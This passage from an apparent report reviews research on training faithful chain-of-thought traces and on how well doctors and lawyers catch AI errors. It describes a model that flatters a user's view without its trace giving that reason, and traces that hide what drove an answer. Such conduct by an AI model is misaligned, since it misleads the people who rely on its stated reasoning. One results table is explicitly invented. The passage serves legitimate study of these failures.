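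Here *p* is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers after the intact trace, and *p*′ is the set it gives after the broken one. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the intact trace and 0.3 after the broken one. Then *D* is 0.9 log(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79. With λ at 0.5, the loss falls by about 0.40. If "yes" stays at 0.9, the loss does not fall.

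On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research abstracts, breaking the trace changed 28.7% of correct answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.3% after this training. Accuracy was 70.8% and 70.1%, respectively. Harmless paraphrases changed fewer answers than before, so the model had not simply become more sensitive to any edit. But when the researchers checked traces by hand, 28.6% of the elements they had targeted on PubMedQA did not bear on the answer. In those cases, the training pushes the model to change its answer for no good reason.

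All three methods teach a model to follow a trace even when the trace is wrong. That helps a doctor's edit take effect, but it also makes the model follow mistakes of its own that it would otherwise have ignored. Ideally a model would give more weight to a doctor's edit than to its own doubtful step, but none of these methods teaches it to do so, because none marks who wrote the step.

### Training the trace to show what drove the answer

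In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write traces that let a reader predict how the model would answer a related question, rather than trying to make the answer follow the trace.

In the main version, the model answers a question with and without an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second language model, the simulator, sees the trace and answer produced with the cue and predicts the answer given without it. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

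In one case, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had saved, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't wrong. Before training, the model agreed without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it wrote that most people would disapprove but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. Training didn't improve the answer, but it made the reasoning that needs correcting visible to a reader.

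For GPT-OSS-120B, the method raised the score on cue-based tests by 35 points. The score combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how often it correctly finds none. On more general tests, where a language model rewrote the question in various ways, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts think this may be because the model cannot identify which features of the question its trace needs to explain.

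The method failed to generalise to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. A Qwen model's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, even though it had trained on the same kinds of cue. Patient records contain many remarks that argue against a diagnosis. If a referral letter says a clot in the lung is unlikely, the model may drop that diagnosis without mentioning the letter.

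Only two of the four methods were tried on medical or legal questions.

| Method | Medical or legal tests | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FRODO | None | Gains of 2 to 3 points over ordinary fine-tuning |
| LIFT | None | Little change for most models, but a 9-point loss for Mistral-7B in mathematics |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | Questions on biomedical research | Loss of 0.7 points on those questions |
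| Counterfactual simulation | Law questions in training, medical exam questions in testing | Usually a loss of 1 to 2 points |

In law, cue-based scores rose by at least 31 points, as in the other subjects. Predictions on the general tests also improved, but not because of the traces, since they improved just as much for a simulator that saw only the answers. In medicine, a smaller model trained only on general knowledge questions with cues went from 24.7% to 71.8% on MedQA, the medical licensing questions. Hase and Potts also found that training made the model worse at rewriting traces, and that giving too much weight to the most informative examples could make cues more influential.

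### From a correction to training data

*Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes a reasoning assistant that logs every step a user revises, together with the revision. The assistant would use this log to choose among the model's later responses or to add the user's habits to its prompt, without changing the model's weights. Yoo reports no experiments.

A developer could also train on such a log. The simplest training example, used for ordinary fine-tuning, is the case with its corrected trace. A preference pair, used for DPO, also includes the mistake. Both responses share the case and the earlier steps, then the preferred one continues with the revised step and the rejected one with the original, so DPO acts only from that step onwards.

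The two versions in a training pair should differ in their medical or legal content and little else. Doctors tend to write short corrections, so a model trained on their exact words might learn to be brief. The infertility study probably harmed its model in a similar way by always marking the hospital's wording as preferred. The developer can reduce this risk by having the model restate the corrected step in its usual style and asking the doctor to approve the result.

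A model may learn a correction for the original patient but repeat the mistake when the details change. Zhou and colleagues tested for a similar problem without retraining, by giving a model its corrected reasoning along with either the same question or a version with different values. It got 92.0% of the repeated questions right, but only 58.8% of the changed ones. With corrections made in expert mode, which lets users do part of the calculation themselves, the figures were 95.5% and 43.5%. The drop was probably larger in this mode because results worked out by hand fit only the original numbers. The researchers plan to add a memory of past errors, but have not yet tested one.

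A correction can also spread too far. Suppose a memo rejects a supplier's claim for late notice, and a partner corrects it because the contract does not make timely notice a condition of payment. After training, the model might start excusing late notice in contracts where timely notice is a condition. The edited step fixes the error for one contract but doesn't show where the correction stops applying. A short reason from the partner would help, and so would a second pair from a contract in which payment does depend on timely notice.

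Regression tests can detect both problems. The developer keeps a set of cases with known requirements and runs them before and after every change to the model. A correction should change the model's output on some cases and not on others. None of the studies above retrained a model on a doctor's or lawyer's correction and then ran such tests, so it is not yet known how far corrections usually spread.

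### One correction to the stroke score

In the stroke example, the faulty trace gives the 58-year-old man a point for hypertension because his creatinine is 1.4. A doctor replaces that step with "The notes record hypertension: 1 point" and runs the model again. The total is still 2, which is correct, but it would have been 2 even if the model had ignored her edit. She would learn more from a deliberately wrong edit. If she writes that hypertension earns 0 points and the total stays at 2, either the total does not depend on that step or the model has checked the step against the notes.

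She reports the error and explains that creatinine does not establish hypertension and the model should use the recorded diagnosis. The hospital sends the developer the case, the original and corrected steps, and the model version. A single pair of steps would probably teach the model little beyond this patient, so the developer writes 200 similar cases with different ages, creatinine values and diagnoses. For each case, the preferred response takes hypertension from the notes and the rejected one infers it from creatinine. The developer trains the model on these pairs with DPO and runs the regression tests. If the tool is a cleared device, the change control plan has to cover this retraining.

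The results below are invented. A response counts as right only if both the reasoning and the answer are right.

| Test cases | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original patient, described in other words | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| New patients with other creatinine values, with and without hypertension | 40 | 14 | 35 |
| Patients with one high glucose reading but no diagnosis of diabetes | 40 | 18 | 19 |
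| Choosing an anticoagulant dose that depends on kidney function | 40 | 37 | 29 |
| Unrelated medical questions | 400 | 352 | 350 |

The first two rows show that the correction worked and carried over to new patients. In the third, it did not spread far enough, since the model still infers a diagnosis from a single blood test when the test is for glucose. In the fourth, it spread too far, and the model now also neglects creatinine when choosing a dose, where it matters, because creatinine was always wrong to use in the training pairs.

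The developer should check whether chance could explain the fall from 37 to 29. Suppose nine dosing cases went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The net loss of two in the last row could mean that two answers got worse, or that 30 got worse and 28 improved. A doctor should therefore read every case whose result changed, starting with those that could harm a patient.

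The developer then retrains the earlier version of the model with added pairs of responses. In some pairs, the preferred response uses creatinine to set the dose, and in others it declines to diagnose diabetes from one reading. The next round of tests needs new cases because the old ones have influenced the training. Even if the model gets 100 out of 100 new dosing cases right, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. An anticoagulant overdose can cause a fatal bleed, so the hospital should also keep an ordinary dosing check.

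## What doctors and lawyers catch when they review a model's reasoning

Someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. In the stroke example, the doctor saw that the model had inferred hypertension from creatinine. Most rules on AI in medicine and law rely on a professional like her to read the output and reject it if it is wrong. But in experiments, professionals often accept wrong output, and showing them the model's reasons has not reliably changed that.

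### When clinicians see a wrong suggestion

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read nine short written cases and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases included an AI model's predictions, some of which were systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

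Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw standard predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop. However, clinicians cannot check an image step by step as they could a written trace.

Experience helps doctors catch wrong suggestions, but only partly. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital would not keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, but doctors might check a more reliable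 tool less carefully.

AI training doesn't remove this automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

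Across six cases, physicians offered sound ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, or 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points, even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

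The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice. But bad advice can also do harm by itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

### Whether a reasoning trace helps

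In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning doctors saw. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers planted no errors but left GPT-4's own mistakes in place.

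Radiologists who saw the reasoning trace did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, or as the first one on its list.

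| What GPT-4 provided | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with a trace | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far less often when it gave a reasoning trace than when it gave a list, but about as often as when it gave only an answer. Every wrong diagnosis in the trace group came with faulty reasoning, so the radiologists always had a mistake to find. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it wrote a trace.

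The trace's advantage may come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 cases right with a trace and 15 with only an answer. The trace still had an advantage after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant effect in cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or equally wrong.

When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a wrong explanation, 94.0% of the radiologists' answers in the trace group matched its diagnosis. Those answers were correct, but the experiment scored only diagnoses, so it does not show whether any of the radiologists noticed the faulty reasoning. A doctor who approved the faulty stroke trace would also be scored as correct.

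In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased output greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from AI, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

### What law students left in their work

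No published trial seems to have measured how many planted errors practising lawyers catch in AI-written legal work. The closest evidence comes from trials that measured the quality of law students' finished work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

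Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 students two newer tools: o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The six tasks included writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint. According to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI* (2025), both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks and reduced the time for five of them by 12% to 37%. The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed.

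The students completed about 250 assignments with each tool, and hallucinations were uncommon in the work they handed in. There were 11 in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent AI. These totals don't include hallucinations the students removed, so we can't calculate what share they caught. Vincent AI's lower total may reflect better output rather than more careful checking.

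A reviewer also has to understand a case well enough to recognise a mistake in it. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues ran a trial with about 100 law students. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start of a project, while the other used it only for the final edit. TaxProf Blog reports that early use did not reduce the students' later understanding of the material. However, it tended to improve weak first drafts and make excellent ones worse, possibly because strong students accepted changes they should have rejected.

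### When checking costs more than it saves

Lawyers would catch more errors if they checked everything, but that takes time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the more efficiency lawyers gain from AI, the more they have to verify by hand, so that AI's net value to them is often negligible. The underlying formula, which Above the Law quotes in words, is simple:

net value = efficiency gain − cost of verification

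Suppose a memo takes a lawyer five hours to write without AI, and AI cuts that by 30%, or 90 minutes. If the memo cites 20 authorities and each takes five minutes to check, she spends 100 minutes checking and loses ten minutes overall. If the tool links every claim to the relevant passage and each check takes two minutes, she saves 50 minutes. Only checking beyond the reading she would do to write the memo herself should count against the time saved.

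Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply, objects that Yuvaraj has no robust new data and that firms use AI for selected parts of a case. The objection is fair because a summary of a two-page letter takes far less time to check than a legal argument. The time savings in Schwarcz and colleagues' trial presumably account for any time the students spent checking, but students may check less than lawyers would because they risk no court sanction for a false citation.

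People are also most likely to skip the difficult checks. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

A lawyer could save time by checking only where her tool tends to fail, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers usually lack the data to do this. Without test results for her own kind of task, a lawyer has to check everything or accept a significant risk. Old results may not help, because a model's performance can change even when its name and version stay the same. The paper adds that a lawyer's certificate shows that a review took place, but not that it was effective.

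Software can take over some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted hallucinations. The best scored 68.8% on F1, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of warnings that were correct. The checkers had most difficulty with real authorities whose content the brief misrepresented, so lawyers would still have to do the slowest part of the checking themselves.

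### Giving one's own view first

A reviewer might judge more independently if she committed to an answer before seeing the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion either before or after the physician's. It then compared the two opinions and criticised both.

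Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The researchers planted no errors, so these results do not show that committing first is useless for catching them. The AI scored 87% alone, so physicians usually gained by following it. A test with mostly good advice will tend to favour whichever arrangement makes people follow the advice more.

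When physicians in the trial answered first and the AI gave a second opinion, the AI received their answers along with the case. Its list of diagnoses was meant to be independent, but in a sample of these cases it included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion that repeats the physician's view is unlikely to correct a mistake in it. The developer could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

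### Putting evidence beside the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

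Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones. The table covers the cases where only CORA or only the physician was right at first.

| Situation | Desirable response | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Adopt CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
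| CORA wrong, physician right | Keep own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. The number of cases is small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so those wrong answers may have been more convincing for other reasons too. The result fits the earlier chemotherapy example, in which real studies could make an unfounded ranking look convincing.

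### Warnings and reminders

An interface can also warn the reviewer that the advice is doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

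The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which one helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The other models would not be expected to repeat an error that the researchers had inserted, but models with similar training could make the same mistake on their own and mark it green.

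The traffic light rated a whole recommendation, not its individual steps. Flagging each doubtful step would show a doctor where to look, but even the best general-purpose model on MedPRMBench raised too many false alarms to do this reliably.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tried reminding physicians of their responsibility. Ninety-six physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed. Telling physicians they were fully responsible had almost no effect. Their final diagnoses were correct 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Reminders that appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed raised accuracy to 71.7%.

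Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Physicians who received the reminders also agreed with the AI more often and revised more of their diagnoses. The reminders may therefore have worked by making physicians accept good advice, and might not help as much when the advice is bad.

### Signing off on an AI's draft

In the trials above, doctors made the diagnosis with advice from an AI. Google has also tested having the AI interview the patient and draft the diagnosis and plan for a physician to approve. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's diagnostic system AMIE in 60 simulated text consultations. AMIE questioned an actor playing the patient, under instructions not to give individual medical advice. It then wrote a case note with possible diagnoses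 and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could read the conversation, edit the note and message, and either approve the message or request a follow-up consultation.

The physicians approved AMIE's message in 93.3% of cases, sometimes after editing it. Their reviews took about 40% less time than full consultations by text took in an earlier study. Independent physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans above those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced doctors who worked under the same restrictions.

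However, the edits failed to improve the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which they made it worse. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the independent physicians may have disagreed about what a good note should contain.

The reviewers did better at correcting factual errors. AMIE sometimes made up or missed details, about as often as the human groups did. In one case, it missed pain in the patient's upper right abdomen and so treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. According to a qualitative evaluation, reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes. They had the full conversation next to the note, which probably helped because they could compare each statement with what the patient had written.

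Reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the justification for its list of diagnoses. A hospital that kept only the approved note would lose reasoning that an auditor might need later, so it should also store the original draft.

Doctors may review a model's reasoning differently in a busy clinic than in a trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Participants know they are being assessed, which may make them more careful, but they have no real patient to protect. When AMIE took histories from real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the doctors who supervised it warned that clinicians might rely on it too much or fixate on its first diagnosis.

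### What a rule about review should require

The FDA's fourth criterion covers whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, but not how many wrong recommendations they catch. The trials suggest that they would miss many. If a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and doctors accept wrong diagnoses as often as Spitzer and colleagues' trace group did, they will accept about 30 wrong diagnoses. Patients might still be better off than without AI, since overall accuracy rose in several of these trials. But a regulator who assumed that reviewers would catch nearly all the errors would badly underestimate the risk.

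Making the professional who signs legally responsible may not solve the problem. Liu and Wu's physicians did no better when told they were fully responsible, although an experiment cannot reproduce the threat of a lawsuit. Approval rates alone are not enough to judge a review, because a rate of 93.3% could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were lenient.

A rule could require hospitals and law firms to test their reviewers with planted errors. A firm might insert 20 invented citations and 20 misrepresented precedents into sample memos, then have its lawyers review them under normal deadlines. If they caught 19 of the invented citations but only 8 of the misrepresented precedents, the firm would know to spend more time checking what the cited cases say. A hospital could do the same with past cases, so that no planted error reaches a patient.

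The planted errors should include faulty steps that lead to a correct answer and omissions, such as not checking kidney function. Reviewers should also have to identify what is wrong with the reasoning, because a doctor can reject a bad recommendation for the wrong reason.
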